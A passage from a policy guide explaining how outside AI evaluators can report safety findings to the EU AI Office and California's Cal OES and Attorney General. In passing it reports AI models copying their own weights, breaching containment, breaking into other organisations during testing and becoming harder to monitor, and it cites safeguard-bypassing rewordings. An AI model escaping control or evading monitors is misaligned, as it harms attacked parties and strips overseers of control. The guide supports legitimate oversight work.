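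Other descriptions of who may use the tool are broader. Pingen includes contractors. AIWI believes the tool is open to anyone who learned the information in a professional context, including suppliers and people who work outside the EU. The table applies these descriptions to six kinds of evaluator.

| Evaluator | Can they use the tool? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancer under contract to the developer | Yes | The Commission names self-employed collaborators |
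| Employee of an evaluation firm under contract to the developer | Very probably | The firm is a contractor, though the employee has no contract with the developer |
| Embedded evaluator | Very probably | Works inside the company for an extended period |
| Subcontractor of an evaluation firm | Probably | Works on the developer's model, but only through another company |
| Researcher whom a developer has admitted to a free-access programme | Arguable | Has an arrangement with the developer and access that the public lacks |
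| Researcher using the public product | Probably not | Has only a customer's relationship with the developer |

Freelancers can use the tool, but it is unclear whether a contractor's employees can. Most evaluators work for an organisation that holds the contract, and the passage that Creatives Unite quotes does not mention a contractor's staff. It would be odd if a freelancer could report a finding but an employee doing the same work could not. The EU Whistleblower Directive, which has covered reports about the AI Act since 2 August 2026, also extends to people working under the supervision and direction of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, so a narrow reading of who can use the tool would exclude people whom EU law protects when they report.

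A subcontractor, such as a virologist whom an evaluation firm hires to grade a model's answers, can also use that argument. The virologist may never have spoken to the developer, but knows about the model only through paid work on it. A subcontractor should explain the chain of contracts in the report, because the AI Office may not otherwise see the connection.

An embedded evaluator very likely has a professional connection to the provider, even if they take no money from it. This is partly because the AI Office's own definition, in the European Commission's *Call for participants* published on 27 November 2026, describes their access to the provider as "employee-like".

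The call is for an online workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. Suggested topics include what access evaluators should have and how long a provider may delay publication of their findings. The list isn't exhaustive, but it doesn't include reports to the AI Office. Evaluators who submit proposals could ask the AI Office to confirm that embedded staff may use the Whistleblower Tool.

A researcher using the public product has a much weaker case, because the Commission asks for a professional connection to the provider and a customer doesn't usually have one. The researcher's evidence is also about how a public model behaves, while the Commission mainly wants to hear about providers' internal practices. A university scientist who tests models for a living would still meet the test as AIWI puts it, because they learn about the models' flaws in a professional context.

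The researcher has a stronger case if a developer that has signed the code of practice accepts them for free access to a version of its model with fewer safeguards, because the developer has then chosen them and given them something ordinary customers can't get. But the researcher does no work for the developer, so the AI Office could reasonably decide either way.

A large contract with the developer helps to show that a person is eligible to use the Whistleblower Tool, but it may also lead the AI Office to treat that person's technical opinion with more caution. The AI Office is developing a way to score external evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

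### Individuals and organisations

The Commission offers the Whistleblower Tool to individuals. An evaluation firm therefore has no clear right to use it in its own name, even if it has a contract with the developer. The firm can use the Complaint Tool, but not for Articles 53 to 55. So a firm that has tested a frontier model and concluded that the provider is breaching Article 55 has no formal channel to report this, unless the firm is also a downstream provider.

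The firm's employees can still file as individuals. A director could submit the firm's test report through the Whistleblower Tool and explain that the firm supports the submission. The AI Office would get the same evidence but would treat the director as the whistleblower. The firm should decide in advance who will file, because if several staff members send separate anonymous reports about one test, the AI Office could think several tests had found the same problem.

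### What happens after filing

If an embedded evaluator files through the Whistleblower Tool on Monday 1 February 2027, then by the response times Pingen gives, the AI Office should confirm receipt by 10 February and say by 19 February whether it is competent to handle the case. It should give feedback on follow-up measures by about the start of May, or the start of August in exceptional cases.

These commitments only require the AI Office to reply, and the reply could be that it has decided to do nothing. The replies are also slow compared with how quickly developers release models. If a model is due for release in two weeks, an evaluator who reports a danger in it may learn before the release only that the AI Office has authority to handle the report, so the report should give the release date near the beginning.

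Someone unsure whether they count as professionally connected may find out fastest through the 14-day step. A rejected report carries little risk if the person has stayed anonymous. According to AIWI, the AI Office also refers cases outside its scope to the appropriate national channels.

### Writing to the AI Office without using a channel

A researcher with no formal channel can still send the AI Office a letter or a published paper. Recital 162, in the preamble to the AI Act, provides that the Office should be able to investigate model providers on its own initiative, following the results of its monitoring. It doesn't restrict where the Office gets its information. It also provides for investigations at the request of market surveillance authorities, so a researcher could try to interest a national regulator.

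An ordinary letter does not come with the Whistleblower Tool's confidentiality commitments or response times, and the AI Office need not reply to it. These drawbacks matter less to a researcher who used only the public product and plans to publish anyway. The Whistleblower Tool is the better choice for someone who has confidential material and probably qualifies to use it.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

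The AI Office also has a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send it a formal warning called a qualified alert under Article 90. The panel must have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model either poses a concrete identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026).

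The first ground allows the panel to issue an alert about a model that nobody has yet classified as posing systemic risk. For example, an evaluator might find that a specialised model trained with less than 10^25 operations gives unusually good help with pathogens. The duties in Article 55 may not apply to that model's developer. An alert could lead the Commission to designate the model as posing systemic risk, and the duties would then apply.

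An alert must give the provider's contact details, describe the relevant facts and explain the panel's reasons. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of the panel's members to vote for it. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026, so an alert needs 31 votes if every seat is filled.

The AI Office must process a complete alert within two weeks. It then decides whether to use its powers to request information, evaluate the model or require measures, and closes the alert if it decides against all three. Before deciding, it can ask the panel for more information, and the alert does not count as complete until the panel supplies it. The AI Office must still make a decision on an alert, which it does not have to do for a whistleblower's report.

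Outsiders have no right to request an alert, but they can try to persuade the panel to issue one. Members may start preparing an alert at any time on their own initiative, and the Commission must publish their names and CVs. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as Chair and Nicolas Moës as Vice-Chair. An evaluator with a finding about cyberattacks could send the evidence to a member who works on that subject. That member would then have to convince about 30 colleagues to support an alert.

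The panel can also hold hearings to gather evidence from stakeholders. If at least three members ask for a hearing, the Chair may ask the panel's secretariat to organise it. The Commission must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded, so hearings don't suit anyone who needs to stay anonymous.

Evaluators should also be careful about sending confidential material to a single member. Members must keep confidential information from their panel work secret, but it isn't clear that this duty covers an unsolicited email. A member's inbox also isn't an official reporting channel. Neither problem arises for public findings.

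A finding might also lead the panel to ask for more evidence. The panel member leading a task can ask the Commission to request documents from a provider if one third of the panel, or 20 members, supports it. The AI Office may refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate. Such a request needs fewer votes than an alert, and it could help an evaluator whose test results are worrying but don't show what the provider knew.

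There is no public record of a qualified alert so far. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, describes the panel's work and mentions none. An alert could still have gone unpublished, because the rules on what the secretariat must publish do not specifically mention alerts. The panel has already influenced enforcement in another way. After a special meeting on 9 October, it contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The AI Office asked the companies for every instance in which a model had breached containment. An evaluator who can suggest a precise question for such a request may therefore be useful to the panel even if the panel never votes on an alert.

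### Reports that reach the AI Office through the developer

An evaluator's findings can also reach the AI Office without the evaluator filing anything. Under the Safety and Security chapter of the code of practice, a signatory's Model Report must include any available reports from the independent external evaluators who tested the model. The signatory must also explain why it chose those evaluators. Including a report does not mean the signatory endorses it, and the evaluators still decide whether to publish it.

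This duty applies only if there is a report to include, and only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. If an evaluator presents its results only in a video call, the developer can describe the work in its own words. Evaluators should therefore write a full report and ask for a contract term that expressly lets the developer send it uncut to the AI Office.

The evaluator normally can't check what is in the Model Report, but it can ask the developer to confirm in writing that the Model Report includes the evaluator's full report. If someone inside the company later tells the evaluator that the developer left that report out, the omission is worth reporting through the Whistleblower Tool.

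Other test results may stay with the developer. The Transparency chapter of the *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* requires signatories to give the AI Office the information in their model documentation only when it asks. The request must state its legal basis and cover only what is strictly necessary. An evaluator who knows of a particular document can help by naming it, since the AI Office can't easily ask for something it doesn't know exists.

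A finding made after release can also matter, because signatories must update the Model Report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for treating the model's risks as acceptable. For example, if a developer has told the AI Office that its safeguards stop nearly all requests for help with weapons, and a researcher then sends the developer a method that gets past them most of the time, the developer can hardly keep relying on that claim. Regardless of new findings, signatories must generally update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

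Researchers without access to the Whistleblower Tool can therefore still affect what the AI Office learns. They should send the developer a dated report and ask whether it will update its Model Report, although the developer doesn't have to answer.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and describe this allocation in their safety frameworks. To reach the right person, an evaluator whose usual contact is on the product team can ask who is responsible for assurance, the internal check on whether the company's risk management works.

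### Serious incidents

The code also affects how quickly the AI Office hears about serious incidents. Signatories must help users and other third parties report relevant information by telling them about any direct channels to the signatory or the authorities. This duty covers only existing channels, so it doesn't require the AI Office to open one for outside evaluators.

Once a signatory knows that its model was involved in an incident, it must send the AI Office a first report within a fixed period:

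- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The five-day period also applies when a model copies its own weights out of the company. An embedded evaluator might see evidence of this in internal logs before the incident-reporting staff do. The evaluator should tell the company at once and note the time, because the five days may begin then.

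It isn't always clear whether a provider has to report an incident. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, questioned whether the AI Act required a report that OpenAI submitted. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argued that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The AI Office may therefore not know about an incident that an evaluator has learned of. If the provider decides it doesn't have to report, an evaluator who is professionally connected to it can still describe the event through the Whistleblower Tool, which isn't limited to serious incidents.

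### What the code promises to good-faith testers

Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for their testing or for publishing their findings. Technical retaliation would include closing an evaluator's account. The promise is in the part of the code on free access to models after release, and it has five conditions. The evaluator must:

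1. not deliberately disrupt the model's availability without permission;
2. not deliberately access or use confidential user data in breach of EU law;
3. not deliberately use the access in ways that pose a significant risk to public safety and security;
4. not use the findings to threaten the developer, its users or others;
5. follow the developer's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

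That procedure must not let the developer delay publication by more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase the systemic risk. This exception may well cover a universal way past a model's safeguards, but it probably does not cover a finding that the developer's published test scores are too favourable.

The promise clearly protects researchers who receive free access under the code. Whether it protects a contractor testing a model before release is less clear, because a different part of the code covers that work. A researcher who just opens an account and attacks the model has the weakest claim to protection, because the developer never accepted them as an evaluator.

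The wording covers testing and publication but does not mention reports to a regulator, so it is unclear whether it protects them. A developer would struggle to justify punishing a confidential report to the AI Office while tolerating a public paper on the same result. The code is also voluntary, so an evaluator may not be able to sue a signatory for breaking the promise.

### Signatories and other providers

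The Commission's list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the provisions on external evaluators. Meta declined to sign the code. Companies can join later, so evaluators should check the Commission's current list before relying on these commitments.

The AI Office's three channels and the scientific panel work the same way whether or not a provider has signed the code. Articles 53 to 55 don't depend on signing either, so a non-signatory with a systemic-risk model must still report serious incidents without undue delay. But it hasn't promised to include outside evaluators' reports in a Model Report, meet the code's incident deadlines or leave good-faith testers alone.

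The Commission's guidelines suggest that non-signatories compare their own measures with those in the code, and warn that these companies may receive more requests for information. Evaluators can therefore cite the code even against a company that rejected it. If such a company released a powerful model without any external testing, an evaluator can point out that the code would normally have required such testing and suggest that the AI Office ask what the company did instead.

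## What the AI Office can do with a report

A report to the AI Office has no effect until the Office decides to use it. The AI Act gives the European Commission, which the Office is part of, powers over model providers, from asking them questions to removing a model from the market. The AI Office alone can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), so an evaluator has no other EU regulator to turn to if the Office does nothing.

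| Power | When the Commission may use it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (Article 89) | At any time | Cannot compel the provider to do anything |
| Request for documents and information (Article 91) | When it needs them to assess compliance | Applies only to the provider |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | When the information from Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk | The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states |
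| Request to mitigate systemic risk (Article 93) | After an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern | Needs the evaluation first |
| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | Where necessary and appropriate | Must be proportionate |
| Fine (Article 101) | When a provider intentionally or negligently breaks the rules or obstructs the Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

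### Monitoring and requests for documents

Suppose an evaluator reports the earlier example, a rewording that gets past a released model's safeguards in 60 of 100 attempts. The monitoring power, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 89*, allows the AI Office to take "necessary actions" to check compliance, including whether signatories keep to the code of practice. Staff could repeat the test through the public interface or raise the result with the provider. The European Commission prefers to start with informal exchanges with providers, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues", and to use its formal powers where these are not enough. A successful report may therefore lead first to an informal exchange that the evaluator never hears about.

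If the conversation doesn't settle the matter, the European Commission can formally request, under Article 91, the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, or anything else it needs to assess compliance. In this example, it could ask whether and when the provider had tested the same rewording, and what the provider did about the result. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider's lawyers may reply, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

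The AI Office can use Article 91 to demand an evaluation firm's test report from the provider, which helps when the firm's contract prevents it from sharing the report. The Office can't use Article 91 to demand the report from the firm itself.

### The Commission's own evaluation

Documents may not show whether a model is dangerous, so Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office test it. The Office can do this to assess compliance if the answers it received under Article 91 were insufficient. It can also do it to investigate systemic risk at EU level, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The second ground is better suited to an urgent danger because the Office doesn't have to request documents first.

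The European Commission can request as much access to a model as the provider's employees have, or more, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure. This can include the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the Commission is testing. An evaluator who couldn't answer a question for lack of access can therefore suggest a test that the AI Office could run.

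The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing, either through a public call or directly from the scientific panel. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider any contract with any provider, including the one under investigation, over at least the previous 12 months. A firm that tested a model under contract in June 2026 could face questions about its independence in February 2027, even if the investigation concerned a different company's model. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but many of the people who know frontier models best have recently worked for a developer, so the Commission may have to choose between experience and independence. The provider can also object to an expert it considers unsuitable.

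### Mitigation, recall and commitments

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, to mitigate systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

The clause on compliance measures doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the main safety duties. For systemic risk, the Commission may request mitigation only if its own evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". So the evaluator's 60 successes in 100 attempts, however carefully documented, are not enough for a formal mitigation request. The AI Office has to evaluate the model first. Article 93 sets no such condition for a recall, though a provider would surely argue in court that a recall without an evaluation was disproportionate.

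The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the provider appears on first examination to have broken the law. The measures can include preventing a provider from making a model available. A provider might challenge this power, because Articles 91 to 93 of the Act don't mention interim measures and an implementing regulation can't give the Commission powers beyond those in the Act.

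Some cases may end without a finding that the provider broke the law. During a structured dialogue with the AI Office, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to mitigate a risk. The Commission can then make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. It can reopen the case if the provider breaks its commitments or gave misleading information, so an evaluator who finds that a promised safeguard is missing should file another report.

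### Fines and the provider's rights

The Commission can fine a provider for infringing the Act, for ignoring a request for information or answering it misleadingly, for refusing access for an evaluation, or for failing to carry out a measure under Article 93. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

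The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A provider with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is only €6 million. The fine may be much lower than the maximum, because the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as any commitments the provider made, including under the code.

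Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general rules on market surveillance. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and give the provider at least 10 working days to respond before adopting it, unless the matter is too urgent. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

At that point the provider can also ask to see the evidence, which may include the evaluator's report. The provider receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with the confidential parts removed. A small number of outside lawyers and experts working for the provider can normally read the whole file unredacted, but may not pass on its contents. The Commission can withhold a document from them in exceptional circumstances, if the likely harm to the person who submitted it outweighs the provider's need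 to see it.

Under the implementing regulation, people who voluntarily supply documents for the proceedings agree to this access. The rules on access and confidentiality have no specific exception for whistleblowers, and it isn't clear how they fit with the Whistleblower Tool's policy of sharing identifying information only with consent. Evaluators should mark anything that could identify them as confidential when they file. If the Commission later decides that it may disclose a marked passage, evaluators have one week to object.

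According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the Commission has five years to impose a fine, starting from the conduct or, if it was continuous or repeated, from when it ended. Steps in the Commission's investigation interrupt that period. An evaluator's records may therefore still be useful long after the model has left the market.

### When the powers apply, and to which models

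The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but the Commission's consolidated text shows no changes to Articles 91, 92 or 93.

According to the European Commission, the Act applies only from 2 August 2027 to general-purpose models that providers placed on the market before 2 August 2025. If an evaluator finds the same weakness in a model from spring 2025 and in its 2026 successor, the report should therefore focus on the successor.

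### Models not yet on the market

Evaluators often test a model before release, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Office can act at that stage. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development activity on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service, but it doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines four readings of Article 2(1) under which the Act would apply to models that a company uses only internally, and the arguments against those readings.

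This became a practical question in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face and Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Google reported a similar incident in September (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Lawyers argue that the exclusion puts such tests beyond the Act's reach (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). But people familiar with the Commission's inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

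The wording of the exclusion favours the lawyers if the complaint is only about how a company ran a test. The Commission has a better argument if the same weakness affects a model already on the market, for example because the provider protects both models with the same security measures. Evaluators who find a weakness before release should therefore check whether it also affects a model on the market.

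If the developer is about to release the model in the EU, the evaluator can report before lawyers settle the question. The AI Office can study the report in advance and send the developer its questions on the day of release, when the exclusion no longer applies to the model.

### What the AI Office owes the person who reports

The AI Act does not oblige the Office to investigate a report, even one with strong evidence. Articles 89 and 91 to 93 provide that the Office or the Commission "may" act, and Recital 162 states only that the Office "should be able to" investigate. The EU Whistleblower Directive requires member states to ensure that national authorities follow up diligently on reports, but it does not place that duty on the Commission.

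The Office has promised replies to people who use the Whistleblower Tool. If a downstream provider's complaint led the Commission to open proceedings, the Commission must let the provider give its views before closing the proceedings without a decision on a fine. The implementing regulation gives no such right to a whistleblower or to an evaluator whose data the complaint relied on. The EU treaties entitle EU citizens to an answer when they write to an institution, so a citizen who sends the Office an ordinary letter should also get a reply.

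### Challenging a failure to act

The European Ombudsman examines complaints of maladministration by EU institutions. Only EU citizens and people or organisations based in a member state can complain, so an American researcher living in San Francisco can't. Complainants must first contact the institution, and must complain to the Ombudsman within two years of learning the facts.

A complaint to the Ombudsman has a reasonable chance of succeeding if the AI Office missed its own deadlines or gave no reasons for rejecting a report. It is unlikely to make the Office investigate, because the Ombudsman's recommendations aren't binding and the Commission has wide discretion over which cases to pursue.

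The EU courts can issue binding judgments, but they are harder to use. Under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a person can sue an institution for failing to act. They must first call on it to act and wait two months, after which they have another two months to sue. The main obstacle is that an individual must normally show that the missing decision would have been addressed to them or would have concerned them directly and individually. The Commission would address a fine or a recall to the provider, not the evaluator.

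Earlier cases from other fields suggest that an evaluator who sued to make the AI Office act on a report would probably lose. In *Star Fruit* (1989), the Court of Justice held that individuals can't force the Commission to bring infringement proceedings against a member state. But in *Automec II* (1992), a competition case, what is now the General Court held that the Commission, though it need not investigate every complaint, must still examine each one carefully and give reasons for rejecting it.

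A downstream provider could argue for the same treatment, because the AI Act expressly gives it a right to complain. Even if it won, it might get only a better explanation for the refusal. A whistleblower has a weaker claim and would probably have to give up their anonymity to sue.

### The enforcement record to December 2026

By 6 December 2026 the Commission had questioned companies but hadn't announced a formal investigation of any provider under these rules. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies.

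Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that the AI Office's questions to companies included what access external evaluators get and how the companies follow up on the evaluators' safety recommendations. An evaluator who knows that a developer ignored a recommendation can therefore help the Office check the developer's answer.

The Office has gone further with OpenAI and Anthropic. It sent both companies formal requests after judging the documents they had supplied voluntarily to be insufficient, as Constantin reports from Euronews. In November, according to Uuk, the Commission asked for more detail on where the incidents had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

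On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc quotes a Commission spokesperson as replying that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers.

There is no public record of an evaluation under Article 92, a measure under Article 93 or a fine. The AI Office doesn't appear to have published how many reports its channels have received, so outsiders can't tell how often a report leads to action. The OpenAI and Anthropic inquiries concern incidents the companies themselves disclosed, so the inquiries are not evidence that the Office acts on reports from evaluators.

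### Whether the AI Office has the capacity to act

Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of the Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. If the rules for the most capable models cover 5 to 15 providers, as the chairs of the code's safety chapter assumed, the Office has about three to eight safety staff for each provider. It can also call on the scientific panel, independent experts and the EU's cybersecurity agency. These resources should be enough to examine a few serious cases.

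The Commission has also shown some willingness to use its powers. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could recall models in extreme cases. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission had not previously publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

In a report cited by Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the policy group Pour Demain found the Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is four times the current number of safety staff, although the two figures may not count the same jobs.

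Pour Demain also helped organise an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk, the letter argues that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Office is not known to have carried out any evaluations, which supports this criticism, though it has had only four months to do so.

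Enforcement may also provoke political backlash. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* describes growing criticism of the EU's digital rules from the Trump administration, and many of the leading developers are American.

The AI Office's record so far suggests that it can question the largest developers and press them when their answers fall short. The office has not yet shown that it can test a frontier model itself or force a provider to change one. An evaluator can make a response more likely by making the report easy to check, by including a test that staff can repeat in an afternoon and listing the documents they should request.

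## Reporting to California's Office of Emergency Services or Attorney General

Unlike the EU, California gives every outside evaluator a formal reporting channel. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs an online portal where any member of the public can report a critical safety incident. Most test results are not such incidents, so evaluators will often find it more useful to report to the Attorney General, who can sue a developer for making false safety statements or failing to follow its own framework.

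### What a portal report must contain

Cal OES links to the portal on its web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the formal title of SB 53. Developers report incidents through the same portal. Large developers also use it to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

SB 53 requires the incident form to include four items:

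1. the date of the incident;
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
3. a short and plain statement describing it;
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The evaluator should take the most care in explaining why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. For a deception incident, the report should show how the event meets each of the four conditions in the definition. Cal OES staff don't have to read reports from the public, so they are unlikely to work out a missing legal argument themselves. A short statement leaves little room for logs, so the report should list the evidence the evaluator holds and explain how the office can get it.

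The four items are a minimum, and Cal OES can ask for more, such as contact details. Cal OES says on its page that people can "confidentially submit" reports, but it doesn't promise anonymity. The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 doesn't require the state's external channels to offer confidentiality or anonymity. An evaluator who needs to stay anonymous should read the whole form before entering anything, and could ask a lawyer to file on their behalf.

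The portal is a poor choice in an emergency because SB 53 sets no deadline for reviewing reports. A developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Outsiders have no such duty, but they should do the same before using the portal.

### Which reports Cal OES must review

Under section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code, Cal OES "shall" review incident reports from frontier developers and "may" review those from the public. It doesn't have to reply to either group. The difference has a practical reason, since anyone can fill in the public form and many submissions may have nothing to do with frontier models. But it means Cal OES doesn't have to review even a careful report from an experienced evaluator. California courts can order an agency to perform a duty but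 rarely tell it how to use its discretion, so an evaluator whose report goes unread is unlikely to win in court.

An evaluator can get around this by also reporting the incident to the developer. Suppose an embedded evaluator finds a deception incident in logs of ordinary work and emails the developer's head of safety on 1 March 2027. The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, in this case by 16 March, and Cal OES must review that report. The developer may argue that it only discovered the incident later, when its own staff confirmed it, or that the event doesn't qualify. The email at least establishes when the developer learned of the evidence.

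The evaluator should file through the portal as well, because the developer might describe the event as a minor software fault, and a second account would give Cal OES a reason to question that description. Developers can amend their reports when they learn more but aren't required to, so an evaluator with important new evidence should send it to Cal OES directly.

### What Cal OES can do with a report

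Cal OES can pass an incident report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. It must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. A federal agency may be better able to assess a report about a model helping with a biological weapon. If the report also contains evidence of a breach of SB 53, the Attorney General is the most useful recipient. An evaluator can ask Cal OES to pass on a report, but Cal OES can refuse.

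From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also produce a yearly report for the Legislature and the Governor with anonymised, combined information about incidents. The report covers only incidents that the office has reviewed, so a low total could make it seem that little had happened even if the public had reported many incidents that Cal OES did not review.

The Institute for Law & AI concludes that Cal OES "lacks clear powers to compel companies to change their behavior". Section 22757.13 lets the office receive, review, forward and count reports, but gives it no power to demand documents, test a model or fine a developer. Cal OES can still influence a developer indirectly by referring a case to the Attorney General, who can subpoena and sue. A pattern in the reports might also persuade legislators to change the law.

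How much Cal OES achieves will also depend on how it sorts reports and whether its staff can recognise a serious one. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, treats how to sort incident information as a decision California still has to make. Michael Chen, a member of the report's writing group, now works at Cal OES, so the office has at least begun to recruit people who know the subject.

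### Confidentiality and public records

California's Public Records Act normally lets anyone ask to see state documents, but SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents. As worded, the exemption covers any incident report submitted under section 22757.13, including one from the public, although CalMatters (2025) describes it as covering reports from companies and their employees. A developer therefore can't use a records request to find out who filed a report.

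The exemption also prevents evaluators from using a records request to check whether a developer reported an incident. They can ask the developer in writing, but it doesn't have to answer.

The exemption less clearly covers a submission that doesn't describe a critical safety incident. If an evaluator uses the portal to send a worrying test score, for example, someone could argue that SB 53 doesn't exempt that kind of report. This is another reason to use the portal only for events that plausibly qualify.

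Section 22757.13 does not prevent Cal OES from discussing a member of the public's report with the developer, and the office may have to do so to check the facts. If only one outside team had access to the relevant logs, the developer could easily guess the source. The evaluator should mention this risk in the report and ask Cal OES to speak with them before contacting the developer.

### What the Attorney General can enforce

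Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, and only large frontier developers can owe them. There are four grounds:

- failing to publish or send a required document;
- making a prohibited false or misleading statement;
- failing to report a critical safety incident;
- failing to comply with its own framework.

The penalty depends on severity, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation. Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million while considering the bill, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of that revenue, whereas the EU's maximum fine is 3% of turnover. SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations. If a developer runs a model for 60 days without a safeguard that its framework requires, the Attorney General might count one violation or 60.

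The Attorney General can also use older laws, most importantly the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and has no computing or revenue threshold. The Attorney General could therefore sue a smaller developer for misleading the public about safety, even though SB 53 provides no penalty against that company. The developer might argue that the Legislature deliberately spared smaller companies. District attorneys and some city attorneys can also bring these cases, so an evaluator can go to them if the Attorney General isn't interested.

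### Sending evidence to the Attorney General

SB 53 doesn't create a special form for outsiders to report a developer's false statement or its failure to follow its own framework. Outsiders can write to the Attorney General's office or use its general form for complaints about businesses. The office also runs a whistleblower hotline for people with information about possible violations of the law, and the Labor Code requires the office to keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review. The office doesn't have to investigate any of these complaints. California's general public records law exempts complaints to the Attorney General from disclosure, but if a case goes to court, the developer may be able to obtain the evidence behind the case.

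To report a false statement, an evaluator should send a dated copy of the statement, the test result that contradicts it, and proof of when the developer received that result. That proof helps to rebut the defence that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

To report that a developer broke its framework, the evaluator should quote the exact commitment from the version in force at the time and show what the developer did instead. Developers can change their frameworks, so the evaluator may need a saved copy of the old version. The evaluator should also consider how the developer might interpret the commitment, because the first public allegation under SB 53 depended on the meaning of a disputed phrase.

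### The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI

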